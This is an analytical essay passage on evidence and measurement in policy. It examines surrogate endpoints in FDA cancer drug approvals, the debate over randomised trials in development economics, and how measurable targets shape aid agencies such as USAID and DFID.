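If the wait for survival evidence deters research, regulators could accept earlier evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions when a surrogate measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It requires companies to run confirmatory trials afterwards. Common surrogates for cancer are tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) cites an analysis that found the time saved by using surrogates "relatively limited".

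A surrogate can track a disease without contributing to the deaths it causes. Men with more extensive prostate cancer tend to have more prostate-specific antigen in their blood, but the antigen does not make the cancer progress, so a drug that lowers it may not extend life. Researchers check a surrogate by comparing many randomised trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival.

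Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer because it delayed progression, but revoked the approval because later trials found no effect on survival. The drug does extend survival in late-stage lung cancer, from 10.3 to 12.3 months. Breast cancer researchers nevertheless rely heavily on surrogates. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* (2022) found that survival was the main outcome in only 12 per cent of breast cancer trials, compared with half of lung cancer trials.

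Other cancers fall in between. In one group of patients with metastatic prostate cancer, *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) estimates that effects on progression, as seen on scans, account for 65 to 78 per cent of the variation in effects on survival. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (2024) puts the figure for progression-free survival at 56 per cent. So even in blood cancers, where Budish and colleagues found that surrogates work well, some are only moderate predictors of survival.

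In *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024) followed 392 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between 2006 and early 2023. The FDA based 78 per cent of them on surrogate endpoints. Researchers later tested 147 of these approvals for an effect on survival and found an effect for 38 (26 per cent). Another 130 still had no such test. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) reports a slightly better result for accelerated approvals, with longer survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials.

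A drug may still be useful even if its trials fail to show longer survival. Patients in the comparison group may receive other treatments after the trial, which can hide a difference in survival. A drug can also improve patients' lives without prolonging them, and 14 of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on quality of life found an improvement.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated what patients gained from 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. Of the 90 approved drug uses, 27 extended survival, 30 did not, and the effect of the other 33 was unknown. For patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, access before full approval added about 76,000 life-years, at an extra cost of $263,000 per life-year. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain, and the lymphoma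 drugs were associated with a net loss of life.

About 31,000 breast cancer patients gained only about 1,650 life-years in total. One reason is that the breast cancer approvals without a survival benefit took an average of 36 months to reach full approval or withdrawal, compared with 16 months for those with a survival benefit. The FDA eventually gave full approval to 51 of the 90 uses, but only 25 of the 51 had evidence of longer survival. For the other 26, it again accepted surrogate evidence.

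Naci and colleagues count only the gains from getting a drug sooner. Budish and colleagues' main argument for surrogates is that they lead companies to test drugs that would otherwise go untested. Surrogates could therefore be worthwhile even if the return on early access is poor.

### Whether surrogates redirect research

Widespread use of surrogates has not made early-stage approvals common. In Elbaz and colleagues' data, 85 per cent of approvals were for metastatic or similarly advanced disease. Seventeen approvals were for treatment after surgery or another main treatment, and three were for treatment before it. Researchers had tested 11 of these 17 for an effect on survival and found an effect for only one drug. Early-stage approvals might have been even rarer without surrogates, but companies can also use surrogates to shorten late-stage trials, which are already quicker.

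To encourage more trials in early disease, regulators need surrogate endpoints that predict survival at that stage, and these are hard to find. One candidate is finding no cancer in the tissue that surgeons remove after drug treatment. Targeted Oncology's *Rethinking Rectal Cancer End Points* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis which found that this result does not reliably predict survival in rectal cancer.

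Validating a surrogate is slow, and no company has much reason to pay for it. Heidi Williams, one of Budish's co-authors, told The ASCO Post in 2015 that once one firm had done the work, every other firm could use the result. The Institute for Progress gives the example of bone density in osteoporosis trials. The effort to qualify it as a surrogate began in 2013 and succeeded only in December 2025, although earlier trials had already collected the data. Researchers still need long-run outcomes to check methods that combine several surrogates.

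Heart disease research shows how public funding can help establish surrogates. The US government funded the Framingham Heart Study for decades, and the study identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. Later trials helped validate both as surrogates, and almost all beta-blockers, ACE inhibitors and statins reached the market on evidence that they lowered one or the other. Budish and colleagues note that it is unclear whether companies would have developed these drugs for heart disease without these surrogates.

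Governments could also keep requiring survival evidence but start market protection at approval instead of patent filing, so that long trials would no longer use it up. This wouldn't make companies less impatient, but public subsidies for long trials could offset both the lost protection and the impatience. Budish and colleagues' data cannot separate the effects of patents and impatience, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap a change in patent law would close.

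## Randomized trials in development economics

Unlike drug companies, which must run trials before selling a drug, governments can build roads or hand out textbooks without testing them first, so economists who study poor countries can choose which policies to test. Since about 2000, many have favoured policies that suit a randomised controlled trial (RCT). Critics call supporters of this method "randomistas", as do some of the supporters themselves. The critics say economists have neglected the policies that matter most, such as tax systems and growth strategies, because researchers cannot randomly assign them to countries.

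### What a trial estimates

Suppose a charity has enough textbooks for 100 of the 200 schools in a district. If it picks the 100 by lottery, the two groups of schools should be similar on average in everything else, from parents' incomes to the quality of teaching. If pupils with the new books then average 54 marks in an exam and the others average 51, the estimated effect of the books is 3 marks. If headteachers had applied for the books instead, the schools that got them might have had more energetic headteachers, and the difference in marks would have included the headteachers' effect as well as the books'.

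A single random assignment can still produce unequal groups by chance. Ravallion (2020), in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, describes a Danish study in which researchers randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups, without telling them, and treated neither group. Eighteen months later, the groups' death rates differed by more than chance would normally explain (p = 0.003). Such chance differences average out over many trials, but any one trial may have a large one.

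Ravallion, a former director of the World Bank's research department, concludes that a randomized controlled trial (RCT) is not always the best use of an evaluation budget. The alternative is often an observational study, which compares people who joined a programme with people who did not and adjusts for known differences between them. In his example, the RCT is right on average, but its small sample gives its estimates a variance of 2. The observational study is off by 0.5 on average, but the same budget buys a larger sample, which lowers the variance to 1. The observational estimate falls within 0.5 of the truth 34 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the RCT.

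The result depends on the size of the bias. If the observational study had a bias of 1 instead of 0.5, its estimate would come that close only 24 per cent of the time, and the RCT would be the better choice. Researchers can estimate an RCT's variance from its data, but they rarely know how biased an observational study is. Ravallion accepts that this counts in favour of RCTs.

An RCT also tests a programme as one organisation ran it in one place. In a Kenyan trial of a programme run by a local NGO, pupils did better with extra teachers on short-term contracts than with regular civil-service teachers. Other researchers repeated the trial, with the NGO running the programme in some schools and the government running it in others. Test scores rose only where the NGO ran it. A funder planning to work through the government would have learned little from the first trial about what her money would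 achieve.

### How trials became popular

The earliest RCT in the database that Ravallion uses was published in 1981 and tested textbooks and radio lessons in Nicaragua. In a Nobel lecture, Kremer (2019) traces the modern wave of trials to Busia, a town in western Kenya. Earlier trials had typically evaluated large government programmes. The researchers in Busia worked with NGOs on smaller projects, so they could learn from one trial and start the next more quickly.

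Some of the first trials had practical motives. According to *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* (Ogden, 2020), Michael Kremer's trial began when a friend at an NGO had to choose seven Kenyan primary schools to receive textbooks. In Mexico, the official Santiago Levy commissioned an RCT to protect Progresa, a new scheme that paid poor families to send their children to school and to health check-ups. He expected the government to lose the next election and feared that its successor would cancel the scheme. The trial's results were generally positive, and Ravallion reports that they helped similar schemes spread to more than 50 countries.

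In 2003 economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Poverty Action Lab, now called J-PAL, which runs only RCTs. By 2020 it listed more than 1,000 completed or current trials in 84 countries. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, two of its founders, shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Kremer. Ravallion finds that the number of published development RCTs grew by about 20 per cent a year, more than twice as fast as scientific publishing as a whole.

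RCTs appealed to economists partly because they had lost faith in statistical methods that inferred causes from existing data. From the mid-1990s, seminar audiences became quick to find flaws in those methods. RCTs were also easier to explain to donors and officials.

### Which policies get tested

Ravallion's database contains 4,501 impact evaluations of development programmes published between 1981 and 2015, all but 163 of them since 2000. About 60 per cent of the evaluations since 2000 used randomisation. The shift to randomisation was faster at the World Bank, where randomised trials made up 19 per cent of the impact evaluations started before 2005, 57 per cent of those started in 2005 and 2006, and more than 80 per cent of those started from 2007 to 2010.

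The share also varies by sector. Ravallion takes these figures from a study of about 2,200 of the published evaluations.

| Sector | Share of evaluations that were RCTs |
|---|---|
| Health, nutrition and population | 83% |
| Water and sanitation | 72% |
| Information and communications technology | 67% |
| Education | 58% |
| Transport | Under a third |
| Economic policy | Under a third |
| Energy | Under a third |

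Researchers may be evaluating transport thoroughly by other methods, so the table does not show that they neglect it. Transport would be neglected if economists who could not randomise a policy studied something else instead, as Ravallion believes many do. He has better evidence in a 2012 report from the World Bank's own evaluation office, which suggests that the Bank's impact evaluations matched its priorities poorly.

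He illustrates the problem with deforestation. A household that cuts down its trees adds to global warming but bears very little of the harm. The textbook remedy is a tax, but only a government can levy one, and few governments would agree to tax some households and not others for the sake of research. In Uganda, researchers instead randomised payments to forest owners who left their trees standing, which a local NGO could make without involving the government. The results are a poor guide to the effects of a tax, partly because payments make forest owners richer and a tax would make them poorer. A government that considered only tested policies would therefore consider the payments but not the tax.

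Researchers can use RCTs to study some questions of tax policy, and Ogden mentions several such trials by the economist Dina Pomeranz. Paying poor households may also be fairer than taxing them. But if researchers choose to test the payment because they can randomise it, the government does not learn whether the tax would have been better.

Ravallion has much less evidence that RCTs favour short-term benefits. He suspects that evaluators neglect projects with long-lasting benefits, but says he has "not seen evidence" of this. He does know that long evaluations are rare at the World Bank, and from experience that they are hard to organise. One reason is that they mostly benefit future projects, so the manager of a current project has little reason to pay for them. This would discourage long studies whether or not they were randomised.

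Ogden quotes a counterpoint from David McKenzie, a World Bank economist who runs RCTs himself. Of 454 development papers published in 14 journals in 2015, only 44 (9.7 per cent) were RCTs. Even among researchers who had published at least one RCT, RCTs made up a median of 30 per cent of their published work. Ravallion replies that randomistas dominate through the authority of their ranking of methods, whatever their share of papers.

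Both sets of figures can be right, because Ravallion counts impact evaluations and McKenzie counts all development papers. Ravallion's count matters more to funders looking for tested programmes, since most of what they find will be RCTs. McKenzie's count is more useful for judging whether economists have abandoned other subjects, and it suggests they have not.

### Pritchett's argument about growth

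Lant Pritchett, another former World Bank economist, thinks RCTs distract economists from what he calls national development, which means a more productive economy, a more responsive and capable government, and more equal treatment of citizens. *Randomizing Development* (Pritchett 2019) begins with an exchange between Bill Gates, who had promoted raising chickens as a way out of poverty in Africa, and the economist Chris Blattman, who replied that giving people cash might work better and proposed a trial in six countries to find out. Blattman called the answer "the best investment we could make to fight world poverty". Pritchett considers the exchange trivial compared with national development.

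To show how much is at stake, Pritchett uses World Bank household surveys to relate each country's poverty rate to its median consumption (half the population consumes less than this amount). The figures below are for a typical country in the poorest quarter.

| Scenario | Share of people living on less than $1.90 a day |
|---|---|
| Typical poverty rate for the country's median consumption | 72.2% |
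| Poverty one standard deviation lower than expected for that median | 68.6% |
| Growth 0.2 percentage points faster for 20 years | 67.8% |
| Growth 2 percentage points faster for 20 years | 35.9% |

The second row represents a country with unusually good anti-poverty programmes. Pritchett reasons that such programmes raise the consumption of the poor without changing median consumption. Differences in poverty between countries with the same median therefore set an upper limit on how much programmes have reduced poverty, and those differences are small. Two extra percentage points of annual growth raise median consumption by about half over 20 years, which reduces poverty ten times as much as the programmes do.

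Some of this contrast is arithmetic, because the poverty rate and the median describe the same distribution. If the median is exactly $1.90 a day, the poverty rate at that line must be 50 per cent. Pritchett replies that a programme could lift people over the line without changing the median. But where 72 per cent of people are poor, the median person is poor too, and poverty cannot fall below 50 per cent while the median stays below $1.90, however good the country's programmes are. A programme that lifted most of the poor over the line would raise the median, and its success would be counted as growth under Pritchett's method.

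The second row also shows how much countries have differed in the past. A programme with far more funding than any so far might do better.

More importantly, the table shows how growth affects poverty but does not show that anyone can cause growth. Pritchett argues that economists sometimes can. He cites China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, which changed their policies partly because of economic evidence and then grew faster. He values the acceleration that began in Vietnam in 1989 at $455 billion, or $6,911 per person. Venezuela's leaders ignored economists' warnings of a collapse, which then happened. Pritchett also acknowledges that Latin American and some formerly Soviet-dominated countries followed economists' recommendations and did badly.

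These cases are weak evidence of how valuable further advice would be. Pritchett picks out famous successes, which don't show how often advice leads to such results. The governments also had other reasons for their reforms, so it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

Pritchett replies that advice does not have to work often. Suppose economists advise ten poor countries, nine get nothing from it, and the tenth grows two percentage points faster for 20 years. Poverty in the tenth falls by 36.3 points, an average of 3.6 points across all ten. The average would be the same if all ten achieved the unusually good anti-poverty results in the second row. But if advice succeeded in only one country in a hundred, the average fall would be 0.4 points. Pritchett accepts that the case for RCTs would be strong if they always produced usable results and growth research did so one time in a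 thousand, but he sees no evidence that the gap is nearly that large.

### The price of a chance at growth

Pritchett's table leaves out costs, which a funder needs in order to compare the options. He supplies some for the graduation programme, one of the best-known successes of the RCT movement. BRAC, a Bangladeshi NGO, designed it for the very poorest households. Each household receives a productive asset such as livestock, temporary income support and training. In trials in five countries, the programme cost an average of $4,545 per household and was raising household income by $344 a year by the third year. (Pritchett leaves out a sixth country, Honduras, where most households chose chickens and the chickens died.)

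A post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, applies these figures to Ethiopia. It rounds the cost down to $1,000 per person and assumes that the gains last forever. With future income discounted at 5 per cent a year, spending $1 billion on the programme would produce benefits worth $1.72 billion. That is $16.54 for each of Ethiopia's 104 million people, far less than Vietnam's $6,911, but the programme would reach only about a million people, who would gain $1,720 each.

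The two figures allow a rough test of Pritchett's argument. If Ethiopia's growth accelerated as much as Vietnam's did, the gain would be worth about $719 billion. A billion dollars spent on growth research and advice would match the graduation programme if it raised the chance of such an acceleration by about a quarter of a percentage point. If a dollar does five times as much good for the very poor as for the average Ethiopian, the required rise is 1.2 percentage points. An economist who believes in growth advice will easily accept that the spending could achieve either rise, but a sceptic can reasonably doubt it.

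### Banerjee's reply

In his Nobel lecture, *Field Experiments and the Practice of Economics*, Banerjee (2020) sides with the sceptics. He agrees that RCTs cannot answer most big questions, such as whether faster growth requires more inequality, but argues that other methods cannot answer them reliably either. The usual answers come from comparisons between countries, which he considers nearly worthless for policy. In 2003 he and Duflo re-examined research on inequality and growth and found that many of the reported results did not reflect what the data showed.

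China is his main example. Its state owns most of the country's capital and controls the banks. Conventional economists in 1989 would have expected this to fail, yet China's economy has been the most striking success of recent times. Nobody knows whether it would have grown faster or slower with a more conventional market economy, because there is no second China to compare it with. Economists therefore can't use China's record to tell Vietnam whether to copy it or do the opposite.

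If this leaves a donor unable to say whether growth advice does more good than harm, she is clueless about it in Greaves's sense. If she follows Kollin and colleagues' bracketing rule, she might then set the effects of the advice aside and fund the graduation programme. But weak evidence does not always make a donor clueless. She may think that advice usually achieves nothing and occasionally achieves a great deal, in which case Pritchett's calculation still applies. The record of harmful advice, however, could make her doubt that the expected effect is positive.

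Banerjee also questions what counts as a big question. For a development economist, he says, one of the biggest is whether very poor people are unproductive or merely trapped. In a poverty trap, people own too little to earn a decent living and earn too little to acquire more. If the trap is real, a single large gift can free them for good. Researchers found signs of such a trap in the graduation programme in Bangladesh. Households that started just below a certain level of assets tended to slip back, while those that started just above it kept acquiring more.

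Pritchett is less impressed by the programme. He calculates a return of about 7 per cent, below the 10 per cent that the World Bank traditionally required of its projects. If the programme's benefits faded at the rate suggested by one measure of spending, it would lose money in four of the six countries. A similar programme in southern India had no effect, perhaps because the local economy was already growing fast.

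Later data partly ease the worry that the effects fade. Banerjee reports that after seven and ten years, the gain in household consumption in Bangladesh and India was as large as it had been after three years, and the gain in income had grown. He puts the benefit-cost ratio well above 1.5 in most countries and as high as 4 in India. The long-run data cover only two countries, so the returns in the others remain uncertain.

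Economists can also make a policy's effects assessable without an RCT, by building a model of how families make decisions, fitting it to existing data and using it to predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested this approach with Progresa. Using data only from families who were not receiving the payments, they predicted how much the payments would increase school attendance and compared their predictions with the RCT's results. The predictions were accurate for girls but two or three times too large for boys. Banerjee points out that this was close to a best case, because the families in the model lived in the same conditions as those who got the payments. Even so, a forecast within a factor of three may be good enough to choose between policies whose effects differ tenfold.

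In the same lecture, Banerjee admits that he tends to ignore all evidence except RCT results. This is close to restricted evaluation, with only effects measured in a randomised trial counted as assessable. He does not defend the habit, and says economics needs better ways to combine evidence of different quality. He adds that his books with Duflo draw on many other kinds of evidence.

### How the trials changed

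Supporters of randomized controlled trials (RCTs) have mostly stopped answering their critics directly. Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud (2020) thank one supporter for coming to debate with them and note that others declined. Their collection, *Randomized Control Trials in the Field of Development*, includes chapters by Ravallion, Pritchett and Ogden. Ogden, who defends the movement in his chapter, chairs the board of GiveWell, which relies heavily on RCTs. He accepts that most of the criticisms are valid but argues that researchers have since changed their methods in response to the same problems.

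The trials have become larger and more varied. One in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh covered a welfare scheme for 19 million people and found a way to save an estimated $38.5 million a year, or about $2 per person. Blattman has randomised access to factory jobs in Ethiopia and policing strategies in Colombia. Other researchers now test the same programme in several countries at once, or design trials to show both whether and why a programme works. If researchers can randomise more kinds of policy than they could 20 years ago, the skew in what they study should shrink.

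But nobody can randomise an exchange rate or a national debt. Ogden agrees, but doubts that academics have much influence over such policies. He writes that tens of thousands of economists have argued for free trade for decades, yet governments were turning against it in 2019. He thinks a typical development economist can do more good by improving how organisations run their programmes. The same argument counts against RCTs, which have not had much influence on policy either. Ogden cites a finding by the volume's editors that fewer than 5 per cent of J-PAL's evaluations had led to a large-scale policy.

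### Returns on USAID's innovation fund

Funding projects with a 5 per cent success rate could be worthwhile if the successes are large enough. Kremer and three co-authors tested this on Development Innovation Ventures, a fund that the US aid agency USAID started in 2010. The fund gave grants of up to $100,000 to pilot an idea, up to $1 million to test it and up to $15 million to expand it. From 2010 to 2012 it made 43 awards to 41 projects, ranging from solar power to election monitoring.

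Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, explains that the researchers estimated the fund's return by comparing the benefits of only five projects with the cost of the whole portfolio, because most projects lacked good data. The five produced net benefits of $281 million by 2019, and the portfolio cost $16 million, including administration. The fund therefore returned at least $17 for every dollar it spent, provided that the uncounted projects did no serious harm.

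For each of the five projects, the team multiplied the number of people reached by the net benefit per person, then credited the fund with a share of the benefit equal to its share of the development spending. One project distributed 6.8 million pairs of cheap reading glasses. A trial had found that glasses raised tea pickers' productivity by 22 per cent, and the team cautiously assumed half that gain for everyone. The fund had paid 5 per cent of the development costs, so its share of the benefit was $31.8 million. Another project put stickers in Kenyan minibuses that encouraged passengers to complain about dangerous driving. The stickers cut accidents by 25 per cent, and the fund's share of the benefit was $2.6 million. The other three projects (water treatment dispensers, software for community health workers and digital monitoring of attendance) account for nearly 90 per cent of the total.

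Kremer acknowledges in his slides that this method does not show what would have happened without the fund. Another donor might have paid for the glasses. But if the other assumptions hold, the fund at least broke even unless more than 94 per cent of the benefits credited to it would have happened anyway. The estimate also depends on which benefits the team counts. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that an earlier version gave a return of 5 to 1, which rose to 17 to 1 with newer data and a wider range of benefits. Kremer discloses that he was the fund's scientific director and helped to develop some of the projects.

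Nine of the 41 projects reached more than a million people, but only five of those had good enough data to count. The team also left out benefits that are hard to price, such as those of better government. Restricting the evaluation this way is safe when the aim is to show that the fund was worth its cost, because leaving out benefits can only lower the estimate.

Using the figure of 17 to 1 to rank funds would do harm. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) applies the same method to a different fund, comparing the impact of its fastest-maturing innovations with the cost of its whole portfolio. The fund with the lower figure may still be the better one, because more of its benefits may have gone uncounted. Kremer warns in his slides against comparing such lower bounds. For the same reason, the 17 to 1 figure does not show that RCTs are a better investment than growth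 research.

It is also unclear how much of the return is due to RCTs. The NYU Abu Dhabi Institute's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), a summary of a talk on the research, reports that projects were more likely to reach many people if they were cheap per person, if a large business or government distributed them, and if development economists had helped test them rigorously. With only 41 projects, these factors are hard to separate. Researchers may also have chosen to work on the most promising ideas.

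### Whether spending followed the studies

Ravallion's figures show a skew in evaluations. This would distort development work more widely only if donors and governments funded whatever researchers had tested, and there is little sign that most of them do. The innovation fund received about 0.1 per cent of USAID's budget, and the Center for Global Development reports that the agency rarely ran impact evaluations of its other work. USAID (2022) counted 11,762 applications to the fund since 2010 and 252 awards, worth $172 million. The *Best Bets Report 2023* (2023) from Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs RCTs, describes the number of evidence-based programmes operating at scale as "still relatively small". Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, struggled to name a single RCT that had helped with the policy questions he faced, even though researchers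 have evaluated more programmes in India than in any other country.

Critics of RCTs often cite evidence that officials ignore the results to argue that the trials are useless. But the same evidence weakens the charge that trials distort spending, because officials who ignore the results aren't using them to set budgets.

A few randomized trials have influenced how governments and donors spend money. Progresa's results encouraged dozens of governments to adopt similar schemes. The economist Pascaline Dupas tested whether charities should charge for bed nets or give them away. Ogden says that her trial largely settled the question, and that GiveWell has relied on it to direct $100 million to free nets. These may have been the best uses of the money, so neither case shows a bias toward near-term, measurable work. But they suggest looking for one among donors who insist on evidence from RCTs.

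The British government originally funded the International Growth Centre to improve advice on economic growth, but Pritchett points out that the centre then paid for an RCT of a single programme, which offered small loans in Morocco. Some donors have moved towards growth, including the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has modelled the returns to funding research that raises productivity.

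Since the US government dismantled USAID in 2025, the innovation fund's former leaders have continued its work independently through the DIV Fund. The new fund offers up to $200,000 for a pilot, $750,000 for a test and $1.5 million for expansion, according to its *Test Bright Ideas Scale What Works*. The expansion limit is a tenth of the old one. Governments or other donors will need to pay for most of the expansion of any successful project.

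The World Bank would be a good place to test whether spending moves towards the sectors that are studied most, because its evaluations shifted quickly towards RCTs after 2005. The test would need data on loans, since Ravallion's figures only count evaluations. If the shift affected spending, the Bank's lending should have moved from sectors such as transport towards sectors such as health, where trials are more common, by more than borrowers' needs can explain.

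## Aid agencies that manage by measurable targets

USAID rarely chose programmes because of trial results, but it constantly had to show politicians results they could count. Andrew Natsios, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2006, believes this pressure skewed its work. His paper *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) argues that the easier a programme is to measure, the less it changes a country.

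### How oversight shapes projects

Natsios divides USAID's work into delivering services, building institutions and reforming policy. If USAID pays a charity to vaccinate children, it can count the vaccinated children within months. If it trains and equips the country's health ministry to vaccinate them, the results come later and depend on officials USAID does not control. Natsios still values this work more, because the ministry may keep vaccinating children after the aid ends.

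He blames the neglect of institutions on the "counter-bureaucracy", the auditors, budget officials and congressional committees that police other parts of government. A 1993 law required agencies to set goals and report whether they had met them. Brian Atwood, who then ran USAID, recalls that the inspector general wanted measurable goals every six months and used poor short-term results to shut programmes down, though some projects needed five to ten years. Officers were penalised for breaking the reporting rules but not for never discussing reform with local ministers. They shifted their effort to the work that was checked, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

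Natsios gave in to the pressure himself. When the White House was planning a malaria initiative in 2005, he offered to run it with central control, standard methods and highly visible numbers if USAID was put in charge. By his account, the programme cut infections but built no local institutions.

US aid spending moved in the direction Natsios describes. Health rose from about 6 per cent of the foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Governance and the rule of law received 8 per cent in 2009, or 4 per cent excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. USAID cut its scholarships for officials and civic leaders to fewer than 1,000 a year, compared with 17,000 to 18,000 "in the 1980s". Natsios doesn't say whether the earlier figure is annual. If it is the total for the decade, the earlier rate was only about 1,750 a year.

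Measurability is one of several explanations for the shift to health. Natsios notes that nobody lobbies against fighting disease, whereas American farm groups oppose agricultural aid and governance projects threaten powerful people in the countries that receive them. The AIDS epidemic also gave donors a strong reason to spend more on health. Because total US aid more than doubled after 2001, spending on other work may have grown even as its share fell.

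### Medicines and institutions

Natsios's main example is PEPFAR, the five-year, $15 billion AIDS programme that President George W. Bush proposed in 2003. Congress required it to spend 55 per cent of its money on treatment, and at least three-quarters of that on drugs. Contractors and charities ran the clinics, some in tents, and largely bypassed health ministries. Staff counted everyone who came in for drugs, which overstated the number in treatment because many never came back. In its first five years, PEPFAR spent little on building institutions except in South Africa, whose government refused American-funded drugs and asked for training instead.

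Natsios concludes that PEPFAR was really disaster relief, and that as relief it was a great success. By 2010 it was reportedly keeping two and a half million people on treatment. He offers no estimate showing that the same money would have done more good if spent on health ministries, and he would need one to show that measurability bias led the US government to choose PEPFAR. The estimate matters because one programme can transform a country less than another and still save more lives per dollar.

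He has better evidence that the reporting rules penalised slow work. When USAID staff were planning a network of Afghan clinics in 2001, they told him the clinics would take six or seven years to show measurable results. By 2008 the death rate among children under five was 26 per cent lower than at the end of Taliban rule, though the clinics may account for only part of the fall, since the figure lacks a comparison group. A study of USAID's democracy programmes from 1985 to 2005 found that they had improved countries' democracy ratings, and that some of the improvement came after funding ended. In both cases researchers could eventually measure the outcome, but too late for an annual report.

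### Honig's test of tight control

Stories about harmful red tape may be a biased sample, because aid workers may remember the rule that ruined a project and forget the rules that prevented mistakes. Honig (2014) acknowledges this in *Navigation by Judgment*, so he collected ratings of thousands of projects to test whether tight control makes aid less successful.

In *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018), Dan Honig analyses more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. He converts each project's success rating to a scale from 1 to 6. To measure an agency's autonomy, he averages up to five indicators from international surveys of aid practice. Three show whether the agency hands control to the receiving country, for example by using that country's accounting and purchasing systems. The other two show how politically secure the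 agency is at home. One of these, for example, is whether it delivers the amount of aid it promised. Honig also asked aid experts how much freedom each agency's field offices had, and their answers correlate with his scores at 0.73.

Honig measures unpredictability with an index of state fragility. Ratings were lower in more fragile countries, but the difference was smaller for agencies with more autonomy. The model predicts that the least autonomous agency's rating would be more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, while the most autonomous agency's would be about 0.06 points lower. Honig's explanation is that field staff know things they cannot prove to headquarters, such as which minister is about to lose his job, and that they can use this knowledge only if headquarters lets them change the plan.

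The pattern was less clear when Honig analysed each agency separately in 2014. The last column shows how far ratings fell for a 10-point rise in fragility, roughly the difference between Armenia and Nigeria.

| Agency | Autonomy | Fall in rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| World Bank | 0.62 | 0.36 |
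| Asian Development Bank | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| JICA (Japan) | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| GIZ (Germany) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| KfW (Germany) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| DFID (UK) | 0.79 | 0.02 |

DFID, Britain's aid department at the time, fits the theory best. The European Commission had the least autonomy, yet its ratings fell less than those of most other agencies. Without DFID, the relationship between autonomy and the fall in ratings is weak. Honig reports that his main result holds after checks for outliers, but nine agencies are too few to rule out that some other difference between them explains it.

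Honig also examined whether autonomy matters more when results are hard to verify. He found no relationship between autonomy and success for projects such as building roads and power lines, but found one for related administrative work. Some of these samples are very small, including 39 transport management projects and 55 agricultural policy projects. In the largest group, 1,530 administrative projects, autonomy mattered about as much as in the full dataset. In *Actually Navigating by Judgment*, Honig (2020) therefore recommends relying on field staff's judgement to build a justice system, but considers this unnecessary and perhaps a disadvantage when building a road.

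### Training sessions and resident advisers

Honig also compared pairs of similar projects by USAID and DFID. In the mid-2000s both agencies wanted South African municipalities to manage their accounts, bills and debts better. USAID held training sessions, often in conference rooms, and recorded how many people attended. DFID placed advisers in municipal offices for two or three years and let them set many of their own goals.

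USAID's trainers met their targets, but people who worked on the project told Honig that the training achieved little. Municipal staff sometimes said they had no time for it. One person described the method as counting "bums on seats". DFID's project also had limited success, but staff and municipal officials reported that its advisers had changed some practices. USAID later placed some advisers of its own, by some accounts because South African officials had seen that DFID's advisers were doing better.

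South Africa was a fairly predictable setting, where, on Honig's theory, tight control should do less damage. However, his evidence comes from interviews. A resident adviser also presumably costs more per municipality than a day of training, so a funder would want to know how much each agency spent to achieve its improvements.

### What project ratings can show

The ratings come from the agencies' own staff, their evaluation units or outside evaluators. They average about 4.3 out of 6, which Honig thinks is probably too generous. This does not affect his results if an agency is equally generous everywhere, because he compares each agency's projects with one another. The results would be misleading if autonomous agencies rated their own projects more generously in fragile countries. His findings did not change when he accounted for who did the rating. Honig also read the files of about a dozen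 World Bank projects and scored them without knowing their ratings. His scores were all within one point of the official ones.

Because each agency is compared only with itself, the data cannot show which agency does better overall, or whether looser control would raise an agency's average. USAID is not in the data because it did not give its projects an overall rating. Some ratings come from reports written when a project ends, which is too early to capture the slow effects that Natsios cares about.

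Honig's results are about how agencies manage projects, whereas Natsios mainly complains about which projects they choose. Honig's only finding on project choice was that agencies with less autonomy did not systematically avoid fragile countries. He did not test whether they avoided work that is hard to measure.

### Why agencies keep their targets

Field staff can misjudge a situation, favour their friends or pursue plans of their own, and headquarters may never find out. Honig accepts that targets and rules limit such behaviour. They also make staff in different places do the same thing, which helps when a standard method works. *Choices, choices*, a post for the International Growth Centre, objects that giving staff more freedom assumes they are motivated, and suggests that agencies hire more carefully.

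Managers may keep targets even when they distrust them. A World Bank executive director told Honig, in Honig's paraphrase, that targets did not produce what the director wanted but were the only way to steer the institution. Agencies also need figures to defend their budgets, so a target can be useful to them even if it does not help the project.

Natsios calls oversight essential and wants to keep financial audits and fraud investigations. But he thinks USAID's targets replaced a better way of finding failures. The agency once had an evaluation office that interviewed the people its projects were meant to help. In one review, the office asked hundreds of Asian farmers about the advisers USAID had provided to teach them new methods. Most said the advisers were no use, and USAID ended the programme. The agency closed the office while it was introducing hundreds of standard indicators.

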